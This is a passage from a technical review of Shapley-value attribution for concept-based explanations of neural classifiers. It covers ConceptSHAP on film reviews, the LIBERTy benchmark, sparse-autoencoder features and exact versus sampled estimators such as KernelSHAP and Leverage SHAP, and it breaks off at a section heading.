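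Rescaling each window's scores to length one also discards information. For the reviews, Yeh and colleagues set scores below 0.3 to zero. A window whose only remaining score is 0.31 then gets a score of 1, the same as a window that matches the concept almost perfectly. The rescaled scores preserve the mix of concepts in a window but not the strength of the match. If mild and harsh criticism lie along the same direction, the surrogate can't distinguish them by their scores, which may be one reason to give them separate concepts.

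Recognising a text concept takes longer than recognising stripes in a few image patches, because people have to read the passages. Yeh and colleagues list the passages nearest to each concept vector and the most frequent words in the 500 nearest passages, leaving out stop words, which are common words such as "the". Many standard stop-word lists include "not" and "too", and removing those would have hidden what one of the four film-review concepts was about.

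Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe SAEfarer, a tool that lets users test their interpretation of a concept, such as a feature in a news-topic classifier that responded to sports statistics. The tool shows example snippets, plots the predicted class probabilities against the feature's strength, and lets the user type in new text to see whether the feature responds. Trying texts that should not match is useful because a list of the best matches can't show that a concept is broader than its label.

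In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the activation at one token can contain information from far away in the text, so the words around the token may not be the ones that produced the match. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single activation vector for each sentence, taken from the token just before the label or, in models such as BERT, from a special token that summarises the input. This treats the whole sentence as one part, so the analyst has to find what the best-matching sentences have in common.

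### Four concepts in film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 37,500 reviews for training and 12,500 for testing. The classifier was a four-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.9. They searched for four concepts and obtained a completeness score of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the surrogate's accuracy was about 0.888, so replacing the activations with concept scores lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

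| Concept | Some frequent words, with counts | What the passages contain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst (168), ever (69), awful (42), waste (34) | direct criticism of the film | 0.280 |
| 2 | not (58), too (23), even (19), never (14) | less direct negative remarks | 0.306 |
| 3 | movies (19), like (18), love (15), good (12) | plot and general remarks | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent (50), perfectly (19), wonderful (19), hilarious (15) | strong praise | 0.141 |

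Some of these labels are much better supported than others. "Worst" occurs 168 times in the 500 passages nearest to concept 1, while the most frequent word for concept 3 occurs only 19 times. The passages nearest to concept 3 include one about waiting for *Return of the Jedi* and one about a character's crush. Yeh and colleagues say that these passages seem to discuss the plot without directly praising or criticising the film, but an analyst would struggle to use that description to predict which new passages match the concept.

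Concept 2 contains a possible shortcut. The numbers 2 and 1 are among its frequent words, and one of its nearest passages mentions the rating the film would normally earn. A rating such as "2 out of 10" reveals the label, so a classifier could predict the class from the number without processing the criticism. The share of 0.306 covers both the ratings and the negative language, so it doesn't measure how much the ratings alone contribute.

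The two negative concepts have a combined share of 0.586, against 0.315 for the positive ones. The absence of criticism is also evidence that a review is positive, so the larger negative share doesn't mean that the classifier recognises negative reviews better. Yeh and colleagues give only global shares for the reviews. With only two classes, the empty coalition would distort class shares based on recall, as it did for horses and zebras.

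### Shares that do not add up

The four shares sum to 0.901, but the completeness score is 0.97. The two numbers should be equal under the efficiency axiom as Yeh and colleagues state it. Rounding can't account for the gap of 0.069, since it would change the sum by at most 0.002 and the completeness score by at most 0.005. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

A non-zero payoff for the empty coalition is unlikely to explain the gap. The shares sum to the full payoff minus the empty one, so the empty payoff would have to be 0.069, which requires an accuracy of about 52.8% without any concepts. A surrogate with no information gives every review the same label, so 52.8% of the test reviews would need to have that label. The full collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a random split would almost never produce a test set that uneven.

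The 0.97 and the shares may instead come from different surrogates. A sum of 0.901 would fit a surrogate whose accuracy with all four concepts is 86.0% rather than 88.8%. The estimation procedure could also explain the discrepancy. Yeh and colleagues used the regression method of KernelSHAP, which usually forces the shares to add up, but in an implementation without that constraint they might not.

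The estimation was unnecessary because four concepts have only 16 coalitions, so the shares can be computed exactly. Printing all 16 payoffs would let readers check the shares by hand and see whether the two negative concepts overlap.

Concept 2 leads concept 1 by only 0.026, and concept 3 leads concept 4 by only 0.033, so the missing 0.069 could reverse either order, depending on which concepts it belongs to. The limited number of test reviews is a smaller source of error, since with 12,500 reviews the standard error of a payoff near the top of the range is about 0.007. The safest conclusion is that each negative concept has a larger share than either positive one.

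### Adding passages to reviews

Yeh and colleagues also tested how the concepts affect the classifier's predictions. For each concept, they randomly picked five of its 500 nearest passages and appended them to every test review. They then compared the new average prediction score with the original average of 0.516. A higher score means a more positive prediction.

| Concept | Average score after appending | Change | Share |
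|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct criticism) | 0.103 | −0.413 | 0.280 |
| 2 (less direct criticism) | 0.364 | −0.152 | 0.306 |
| 3 (plot and general remarks) | 0.594 | +0.078 | 0.174 |
| 4 (strong praise) | 0.678 | +0.162 | 0.141 |

All four changes go in the expected direction, but the effect sizes don't follow the same order as the shares. Concept 1 moves the score almost three times as far as concept 2 but has a smaller share. Among the positive concepts, concept 4 has twice the effect of concept 3 but the smallest share of all.

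Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, and so contributes more to the completeness score. For example, suppose harsh criticism alone identifies 40 of 100 negative reviews, mild criticism alone identifies 70, and the two together identify 80. If the payoff is the fraction identified, harsh criticism gets a share of (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 and mild criticism gets (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. Adding a harsh passage to a review could still change the prediction far more than adding a mild one, because the appending test measures how much the classifier's output changes, whereas the share depends on how many reviews the concept helps classify correctly.

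The suggestion is plausible, but Yeh and colleagues didn't check it, which they could have done by counting the reviews that the surrogate gets right with concept 2 and wrong without it. They also didn't report a control with random passages, so some of the smaller changes may come from adding fifty disconnected words. The passages also contain more than the concept they represent. If "worst" has a strong effect by itself, any passage with that word would lower the score, whether or not concept 1 describes how the classifier works.

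### Named concepts with known effects

Nobody knows how much each concept in a real review should count. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using generated texts. Equations set the value of each concept from other concepts and random noise, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of about 300 to 350 words. Each text follows a template and includes details about an invented person.

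The method measures a concept's effect by changing its value, recomputing every concept that depends on it, and regenerating the text with the same template, the same personal details and no random sampling. The change in the classifier's output is the concept's effect on that text. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, from which the classifier predicts exposure to workplace violence; forum posts from people with migraine, sinusitis or influenza; and personal statements from job applicants of three quality levels.

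The concepts in these datasets already have names, such as gender or dizziness, so Toker and colleagues adapted ConceptSHAP by skipping the discovery step. They obtained a vector for each concept as in TCAV and computed Shapley shares for these fixed vectors. They did this for three language models, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which they had fine-tuned on each task.

Their measure, order-faithfulness, is the fraction of concept pairs that an explanation ranks in the same order as the measured effects. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. For comparison, the last column gives the average score of the benchmark's best method on the same three models. That method finds existing texts that resemble the original but differ in the chosen concept, and compares the predictions.

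| Dataset | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | ConceptSHAP average | Best matching method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.381 | 0.333 | 0.619 | 0.444 | 0.921 |
| Disease | 0.524 | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.857 |
| Job applications | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.464 | 0.845 |

Toker and colleagues report an average of 0.448 for job applications, but their three values average 0.464. By either average, ConceptSHAP ranked the concepts no better than chance. It may not have done worse than chance, since the scores of random rankings of seven concepts vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

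The paper lists ConceptSHAP's top three concepts for two cases. For Qwen-2.5 on workplace violence, ConceptSHAP chose gender, race and seniority, while the concepts with the largest effects were gender, department and age. For DeBERTa-v3 on diseases, it chose dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness, while the concepts with the largest effects were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. It got one of the three concepts right in each case, fewer than the average of 1.3 expected from picking three of seven concepts at random.

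The two rankings may disagree partly because they measure different things. In one pair of interviews, changing the nurse's gender also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends on gender in the equations. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the effect of that move. ConceptSHAP treats department as a separate player and divides the credit between gender and department, so the rankings could differ even if both were computed perfectly.

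Gender has no natural "absent" value either. For this reason, Toker and colleagues applied another method, which erases concepts from the activations, only to the disease data, where a symptom can be missing. But ConceptSHAP had its lowest average on that dataset, so the lack of an absent value can't fully explain its low scores. Weak classifiers may also have added noise. Qwen-2.5 classified only 49% of the job applications correctly. If guessing is right a third of the time, a change of one percentage point in surrogate accuracy changes the completeness score by 0.06.

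The results are a good reason not to use ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors to rank the influence of attributes such as race and gender. They are weaker evidence about discovered concepts, because a vector trained to separate texts by gender may not be a direction that the classifier uses, whereas the search of Yeh and colleagues adjusts the vectors until they preserve the predictions. LIBERTy can't test discovered concepts directly, because its equations contain no variables for them. Still, in the film reviews, where the concepts were discovered, the ranking by share also differs from the ranking by effect.

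### Features from sparse autoencoders

Recent work on language models mostly uses concepts from sparse autoencoders. Le Bail and colleagues adapted these autoencoders to text classification in ClassifSAE, which they compared with ConceptSHAP and three other baselines on seven language models and four datasets. In ClassifSAE, the autoencoder and a small classifier are trained together to reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the autoencoder's features. This concentrates the relevant concepts in a short list. ClassifSAE scores features by removing them one at a time, but the short list could make Shapley attribution feasible.

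Two of its measures would improve a ConceptSHAP analysis. Recovery accuracy is how often the prediction stays the same when the concepts replace the original activations. The other is a feature's average effect on only the sentences that activate it. If a feature is active in 2% of sentences and removing it changes the label in half of those, its average effect is 1% over the whole dataset but 50% on the sentences that activate it.

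The most direct test of Shapley shares for such features comes from Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features from its seventh layer. From these features at the last token, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The shares explain the predictions of this probe, which was 76.1% accurate, and not GPT-2 itself.

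A linear probe has no interactions, so the exact share of feature $j$ for sentence $x$ is

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a small neural network on 116 of the features, for which the shares take more work.

To test whether GPT-2 uses the features, they increased one feature at a time at the last token and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared these changes with each feature's average share over 2,000 sentences. The table gives rank correlations across the 116 features, and an asterisk marks those that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

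| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Shapley share, small network | 0.279* | −0.157 |

The shares gave a modest indication of how much a feature matters, but no indication of whether it makes the output more positive or negative. Even the correlations with the size of a feature's effect are fragile, since none remained statistically significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features.

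The direction is probably lost in the averaging. Over many sentences, a feature's average share is $w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in those sentences. Both averages come from the same kind of text, so their difference should be close to zero. Its sign then depends largely on which 100 sentences form the background, and a negative difference reverses the sign of the weight. The raw weight doesn't have this problem, which is consistent with its correlation of 0.410. Averaging signed shares over all sentences is therefore an unreliable way to find a feature's direction for a whole dataset.

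Shares for individual sentences did somewhat better than averaged shares in a test that removed features instead of increasing them. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with the direction of the effect for the linear probe was 0.144 for the individual shares and −0.311 for the averaged shares. The improvement was consistent across sentences, but the correlation was still weak.

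Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested the shares on sentences they had edited themselves, so they knew what had changed. They deleted the only sentiment word in 100 pairs and appended a short clause, such as "it was awful", in another 100. They scored how well the shares identified the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shares scored 0.792 for insertions and only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

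They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, and suggest that this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edits could also explain the difference. The appended clause always puts the sentiment word right next to the last token, where the features are measured, while the deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. Inserting and deleting the same word at the same position would distinguish between the two explanations.

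## Computing the shares exactly and approximately

The time needed to compute Shapley shares is the number of coalitions evaluated multiplied by the time each evaluation takes. The number of coalitions doubles with each added concept, and the evaluation time depends on the payoff. Rerunning a fixed surrogate may take a fraction of a second per coalition, while refitting it can take a minute or more.

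| Concepts | Coalitions | Time at 0.1 seconds each | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours | 2 years |
| 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 29 million years | 17 billion years |

For the segments of a single photograph, CONE-SHAP reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate by using only coalitions of neighbours, and Per-Input Equivalence reduces the computation for each evaluation by using a small surrogate model.

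Computing the payoff also takes less compute with fewer validation images, but the estimate is less precise. At an accuracy of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.005 with 2,965 images and 0.013 with 500. If every coalition uses the same 500 images, evaluating more coalitions can't remove the error from the choice of images.

### Exact enumeration

With few concepts, the analyst can evaluate every coalition once, store the payoffs in a table and apply the Shapley formula to the table. Storing the payoffs avoids repeated evaluations, because each payoff enters the share of every concept. Ten concepts have 5,120 marginal contributions, each the difference of two payoffs, so a program that recalculates the payoffs every time runs 10,240 evaluations instead of 1,024.

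Storing which images the surrogate classified correctly for each coalition lets the analyst compute the shares for every class from the same evaluations. The analyst can also resample the validation images and recompute the shares each time to see how much they depend on the particular images. Enumerating every coalition removes only the error from skipping some of them. The shares still depend on the choice of images and, if the surrogate is refitted, on randomness in its training.

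### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling follows the picture of players entering a room:

1. Put the concepts in a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the concepts one at a time, evaluating the payoff after each addition.
3. Credit each change in the payoff to the concept just added.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each concept's credits.

Averaging a concept's credit over uniformly random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its share. Within each order, the credits sum to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, so the estimated shares always have the right total. An order of $n$ concepts takes at most $n$ new evaluations, because every order starts from the same empty coalition.

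Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of orders. It limits the probability that an average of $M$ independent values misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more, when all the values lie in a range of width $R$:

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2M\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right)$$

The probability that at least one of $n$ concepts misses by that much is at most $n$ times the right-hand side. Setting this product equal to the acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $M$ gives

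$$M \ge \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

If marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, then $R = 2$. For an error below 0.05 on all 53 animal concepts with 95% confidence, the formula requires 800 × ln(2,120), or about 6,100 orders. These orders require about 325,000 evaluations, which take nine hours at 0.1 seconds each and more than seven months at one minute each.

Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of orders required. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts, although each order also gets longer. It also depends on the range of possible contributions, which can be wider for ConceptSHAP's class payoffs. With two balanced classes and an accuracy of 0.9, these payoffs divide recall by 0.4, so a contribution can be anywhere from −2.5 to 2.5, and the bound requires 6.25 times as many orders as it would for a range of −1 to 1.

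### Why the bound is pessimistic

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a concept's contribution is −1 in half the orders and 1 in the other half. Real contributions vary much less. If no concept ever lowers the payoff, the contributions in each order are nonnegative and sum to about 1, so the average contribution of 53 concepts is about 0.02. Restricting contributions to between 0 and 1 is alone enough to reduce the required number of orders from about 6,100 to about 1,500.

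The samples themselves provide a better estimate of the error. If a concept's contributions have standard deviation $s_i$ over $M$ orders, the standard error of its share is $s_i/\sqrt{M}$. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true share of one concept about 95% of the time. To cover all 53 at once, the intervals have to extend about 3.3 standard errors on either side. 44 orders are enough for an error of 0.05 on every concept if the standard deviation is 0.1. This takes about 2,300 evaluations, less than 1% of the number the bound requires.

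An analyst can therefore run 50 orders, calculate the standard deviations and decide how many more are needed. To test whether stripes rank above grass, the analyst should subtract the two contributions within each order and calculate the standard error of the differences. Contributions from the same order are related, so combining their separate standard errors would give the wrong standard error for the difference.

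Estimated errors can be too small when a concept has a large effect only in rare situations. Suppose the payoff is 1 when all 53 concepts are present and 0 otherwise. Each concept then contributes only when it is added last, so its share is 1/53, or about 0.019. In 50 random orders, a given concept has a 39% chance of never coming last, in which case both its estimated share and its estimated error are zero.

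### KernelSHAP as a regression

Permutation sampling uses each payoff for at most two concepts per order, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses each payoff to estimate all the shares together. It approximates the game by one in which every concept adds a fixed amount, and looks for the amounts that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

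subject to the constraint that the amounts sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley value, even when the concepts interact and no set of fixed amounts can match every payoff.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten concepts, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has about 0.0014, one seventieth as much. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Lundberg and Lee interpret this as an infinite weight, which forces the approximation to match those two payoffs exactly. The sum constraint has the same effect.

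The zebra game has three concepts, and all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/3. The weights therefore don't affect the solution, and the quantity to minimise is

$$(\phi_A-0.5)^2+(\phi_B-0.1)^2+(\phi_C-0.3)^2+(\phi_A+\phi_B-0.5)^2+(\phi_A+\phi_C-0.9)^2+(\phi_B+\phi_C-0.4)^2$$

Because the three shares sum to 0.9, $\phi_A+\phi_B$ equals $0.9-\phi_C$, and the other two pairs can be rewritten in the same way. This leaves

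$$2(\phi_A-0.5)^2+(\phi_B-0.1)^2+\phi_B^2+(\phi_C-0.3)^2+(\phi_C-0.4)^2$$

The minimum for stripes is at 0.50. For grass it is halfway between 0.1 and 0, at 0.05, and for the body it is halfway between 0.3 and 0.4, at 0.35. These match the shares from the original formula and already sum to 0.90, so they need no correction. Other games do need one. When three concepts are worth 1 together and 0 otherwise, the same steps give each concept 0.5, for a total of 1.5, and the constraint lowers each share to 1/3.

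KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\pi$ and fits the regression only to those, because including every coalition would require as many payoff evaluations as computing the shares exactly. The sampled coalitions get equal weight in the regression because the sampling already accounts for $\pi$. Solving the regression for 53 concepts takes almost no time compared with evaluating the payoffs.

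Yeh and colleagues used KernelSHAP but report neither the number of coalitions they sampled nor an estimate of the error. A correct total would not show that the individual shares are accurate, because KernelSHAP's constraint forces the shares to sum to that total however small the sample.

### Evaluating coalitions in pairs

The cheapest improvement to either method is to evaluate each coalition along with its complement, the coalition of all the other concepts. The reason becomes clear when the terms of the Shapley formula are rearranged. The payoff of a coalition $T$ that contains concept $i$ appears with a plus sign, and the payoff of its complement appears with a minus sign and the same weight:

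$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{(|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T)-v(N\setminus T)\bigr]$$

The shares depend only on the difference in payoff between each coalition and its complement. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) calls half this difference the odd component of the game. The rest of the payoff, the even component, is the same for both coalitions and has no effect on any share. It adds noise to the estimate if the analyst evaluates only one of the two coalitions, but cancels if the analyst evaluates both.

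In permutation sampling, the equivalent step is to run each order forwards and backwards. In the zebra game, the order grass, stripes, body gives contributions of 0.1 for grass, 0.4 for stripes and 0.4 for the body. The reverse order gives 0, 0.6 and 0.3. Averaging just these two orders gives the exact shares of 0.05 for grass, 0.50 for stripes and 0.35 for the body.

This works for any game in which concepts interact only in pairs. Every other concept comes before stripes in exactly one of the two orders, so the average includes half of each joint effect, which is what the Shapley value assigns. In such games, a concept's share is also the average of what it adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to all the others:

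$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

For 53 concepts, this formula needs only 108 evaluations. It gives a useful first approximation and can also reveal interactions among three or more concepts. If its results don't sum to the required total, such interactions exist, as in the game where three concepts are worth 1 only together. A correct total doesn't rule them out, because their effects can cancel. They are likely when payoffs are based on accuracy, because a surrogate may need several concepts before its predicted label changes.

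### Leverage-score sampling

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were a reasonable guess. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) derived better ones from leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. They proved that in this regression, a coalition of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom{n}{s}$. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then choosing a random coalition of that size.

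With 53 concepts, about 22% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions of 1 or 52 concepts, compared with 4% for leverage sampling. Only 106 such coalitions exist, so a KernelSHAP sample of 1,000 would repeat many of them. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, avoids repeats, evaluates coalitions in pairs, and adjusts the regression weights for each pair's probability of being included.

They tested it on eight datasets with tree-based models, for which another algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values. The optimised KernelSHAP in the table comes from the widely used SHAP library, and it also uses pairs and avoids some repeats. Each method had ten evaluations per player. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact shares, divided by the squared length of the exact ones. The table gives the mean error for four of the datasets.

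| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Optimised KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Averaged over all the datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP. The errors are squared, so 0.0139 means Leverage SHAP's estimates were off by about 12% of the length of the exact share vector, compared with 15% for the optimised KernelSHAP and 34% for the basic version.

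Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from techniques that both better methods use. Musco and Witter removed these from Leverage SHAP one at a time and found that pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more. Avoiding repeats reduced it by a factor of about two in a typical game with few players, but made little difference in games with many.

The theoretical guarantee requires on the order of $n\log n$ evaluations, but it directly covers only how well the estimated shares fit the payoffs. The resulting bound on the error of the shares also depends on how far the game is from additive. In experiments, the regression methods became less accurate as games became less additive. Concepts that strongly overlap or reinforce one another therefore require a larger sample, and the results from tree-based models don't show how much larger.

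*Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for neural networks and uses them to check the estimators. Leverage SHAP again had lower errors than KernelSHAP.

Theoretical bounds are less helpful for choosing between estimators. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a sample proportional to $n\log^2 n$ is enough for the leading term to dominate the error of Leverage SHAP, while the corresponding result for KernelSHAP requires $n\log^4 n$. But in *Adalina* (2026), the bound for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP is nine times larger with leverage sampling than without it. Both papers only show that certain sample sizes are sufficient, so a larger bound doesn't imply a worse method.

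### Richer approximations and adaptive sampling

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP approximate the game by a sum of fixed amounts, one per player. Later methods use approximations that can also represent interactions, then calculate the Shapley values of those approximations. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for groups of players to the regression, and it estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduces OddSHAP, which fits only the odd component of the game. This halves the number of candidate terms, so the same number of evaluations can support a more detailed approximation.

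Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits decision trees to the sampled payoffs. It calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, then corrects them with an estimate based on the trees' errors. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. But in the neural-network tests of *Verified SHAP*, a tree-based estimator called TreeMSR performed very differently across datasets, so Leverage SHAP is a safer default for concept games built on a network.

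*ShaplEIG* chooses each coalition based on the payoffs of the previous ones, which none of the methods above do. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the payoff of every coalition with an uncertainty for each prediction. The model also estimates how much each player matters. If grass has had little effect so far, two coalitions that differ only in grass should have similar payoffs, and evaluating both would add little information. The method evaluates the coalition expected to reduce the uncertainty about the shares the most, then refits the model.

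*ShaplEIG* is intended for games in which evaluating a coalition means retraining a model, as with a refitted surrogate. Its experiments use at most 512 evaluations, which would take about 8.5 hours at one minute each. Rundel and colleagues say that its way of choosing coalitions substantially reduces the number of evaluations needed, but that the calculations between evaluations can take hours or days.

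Their own method, ShapleyOG, reduces that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 with the same accuracy. It models only the odd component, selects coalitions in pairs and refits some of the model's settings less often. When each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and the budget was several thousand evaluations, it had lower errors on average than the leading non-adaptive estimators for the same total computing time. When evaluations are much faster, a simpler method can evaluate more coalitions in the same time.

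Refitting surrogates can also make the payoffs noisy, because training the same surrogate twice can give slightly different values. In Musco and Witter's tests with noisy payoffs, Leverage SHAP did at least as well as the other estimators when the noise was low or moderate. Using the same random seed for every refit makes the results repeatable, but they may still depend on the seed.

### The shortcut for linear payoffs

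Some games need no coalitions at all, as with the linear probe on GPT-2's features. Suppose the payoff is a weighted sum of concept scores, where a present concept has its actual score $s_j$ and an absent one has a baseline score $b_j$:

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}w_j s_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j b_j$$

Adding concept $j$ replaces $b_j$ with $s_j$ and changes the payoff by $w_j(s_j-b_j)$, whichever other concepts are present. The Shapley value averages this amount over all coalitions, so

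$$\phi_j=w_j\,(s_j-b_j)$$

If stripes have a weight of 4, a score of 0.7 in a photograph and a baseline of 0.1, their share is 4 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 2.4. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models whose inputs are independent, with the average input as the baseline.

The formula applies to the last layer of many networks, which is where MCD uses it. The logit for class $k$ is $u_k\cdot a+d_k$, where $a$ is the last hidden activation vector, $u_k$ the weight vector of the class and $d_k$ a constant. Suppose the analyst writes the activations as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, $a=\sum_j s_j c_j+r$. The logit is then

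$$\sum_j s_j\,(u_k\cdot c_j)+u_k\cdot r+d_k$$

and the weight of concept $j$ is $u_k\cdot c_j$. The analyst can make the remainder a player, as MCD does with its complement, or include it in every coalition.

Several conditions have to hold. Every operation between the concepts and the logit must be linear. Averaging over image positions is linear, but a hidden layer that sets negative values to zero is not. The payoff must be the logit, because converting logits to probabilities or labels makes the concepts interact. Each concept's score must also be its coefficient in the sum above. If the vectors for stripes and grass aren't perpendicular, using their inner products with the activations as scores counts their overlap twice.

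ConceptSHAP doesn't meet these conditions, even at the last layer, because its threshold, rescaling, surrogate and accuracy measure are all non-linear.

When the conditions hold, the formula also works for the difference between two logits. If stripes have a weight of 4 for "zebra" and −3 for "horse", their weight for the difference is 4 − (−3) = 7, and their share of the difference in the example photograph is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2.

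### The approximation for neurons in WWW

A single layer of an image network can have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so methods that treat neurons as players need something faster than sampling. Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, name each neuron by comparing the images that activate it most with a list of words. They then score its contribution to the output $f$ for an image $x$ as

$$w(x)=\bigl|f(x)-f(x;\,a\leftarrow 0)\bigr|=\bigl|a\,\nabla_a f(x)\bigr|$$

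where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\nabla_a f$ the rate at which the output changes with it. One run forwards through the network and one backwards give the scores of all the neurons. The method averages them over a class's images to find the neurons that matter most for the class. The code for *WWW* (2024) performs this calculation in advance, before producing any explanations.

Ahn and colleagues call this a Taylor approximation of the Shapley value, but it makes two simplifications. The first expression measures the effect of removing the neuron while all the others are present, so it covers only one of the coalitions in the Shapley formula. The second estimates that effect from the slope at the current activation, which is exact only if the output changes linearly as the activation falls to zero.

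This can matter a lot when neurons are redundant. Suppose the output is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, and the slope with respect to each activation is zero. Each neuron therefore has a WWW score of zero but a Shapley value of 0.5. Because of the absolute value, the scores also don't show whether a neuron supports a class or counts against it, and they need not sum to anything meaningful.

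At the last layer, the approximation is much better. If $f$ is a logit and only averaging and a linear layer follow, $a\,\nabla_a f$ is the exact share with a baseline of zero, and the WWW score is its absolute value. Consistent with this, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) say in *CE-FAM* that the Shapley approximation restricts WWW's contributions to concepts in the last block of a ResNet-50. They also found that WWW labelled several neurons "fish" in a picture of a tench and that these neurons responded to similar regions, so their scores must be combined to get the total contribution of "fish".

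CE-FAM can measure contributions at any layer. It masks up to 20 of a concept's most important channels one by one and records how far the class probability falls. The result can be negative, but it isn't a Shapley value either, because CE-FAM masks the channels in only one fixed order. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the two methods' contributions only by looking at examples, because nobody knows the true values. Ahn and colleagues likewise ran numerical tests only on the neurons' names, not on their contributions.

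### Choosing an estimator

If the payoff is linear in the concept scores, the formula above gives exact shares for any number of concepts. Otherwise, the choice of method depends mainly on how many evaluations the analyst can run.

| Concepts | About 0.1 seconds or less per evaluation | About a minute per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | Enumerate all coalitions | Enumerate all coalitions (at most 8.5 hours) |
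| 10 to 16 | Enumerate (at most 2 hours) | Adaptive sampling with a few hundred evaluations |
| 17 to 20 | Enumerate if a day is acceptable, otherwise Leverage SHAP | Adaptive sampling |
| More than 20 | Leverage SHAP, or ShapleyOG if evaluations take about 0.1 seconds | Adaptive sampling, after merging or grouping concepts |

Permutation sampling with reversed orders is a good alternative to Leverage SHAP when simple error estimates matter more than efficiency. Each order and its reverse should count as one observation in the standard error, because their results aren't independent. Leverage SHAP doesn't produce separate observations for each concept, but an analyst can run it ten times with different random seeds, average the results and calculate the standard error from their spread.

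With more than 20 concepts, the analyst can check the estimator's accuracy on a smaller game. This involves picking 12 concepts, keeping the others present throughout and evaluating all 4,096 coalitions, which takes about seven minutes at 0.1 seconds each. Comparing the estimator's results with the exact shares then gives its error on that game. Ten evaluations per concept, as in Musco and Witter's comparison, is a reasonable starting point, or 530 evaluations for the 53 animal concepts. If doubling the number changes the order of the leading concepts, the sample is still too small to rank them.

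## What a concept's share does and does not mean

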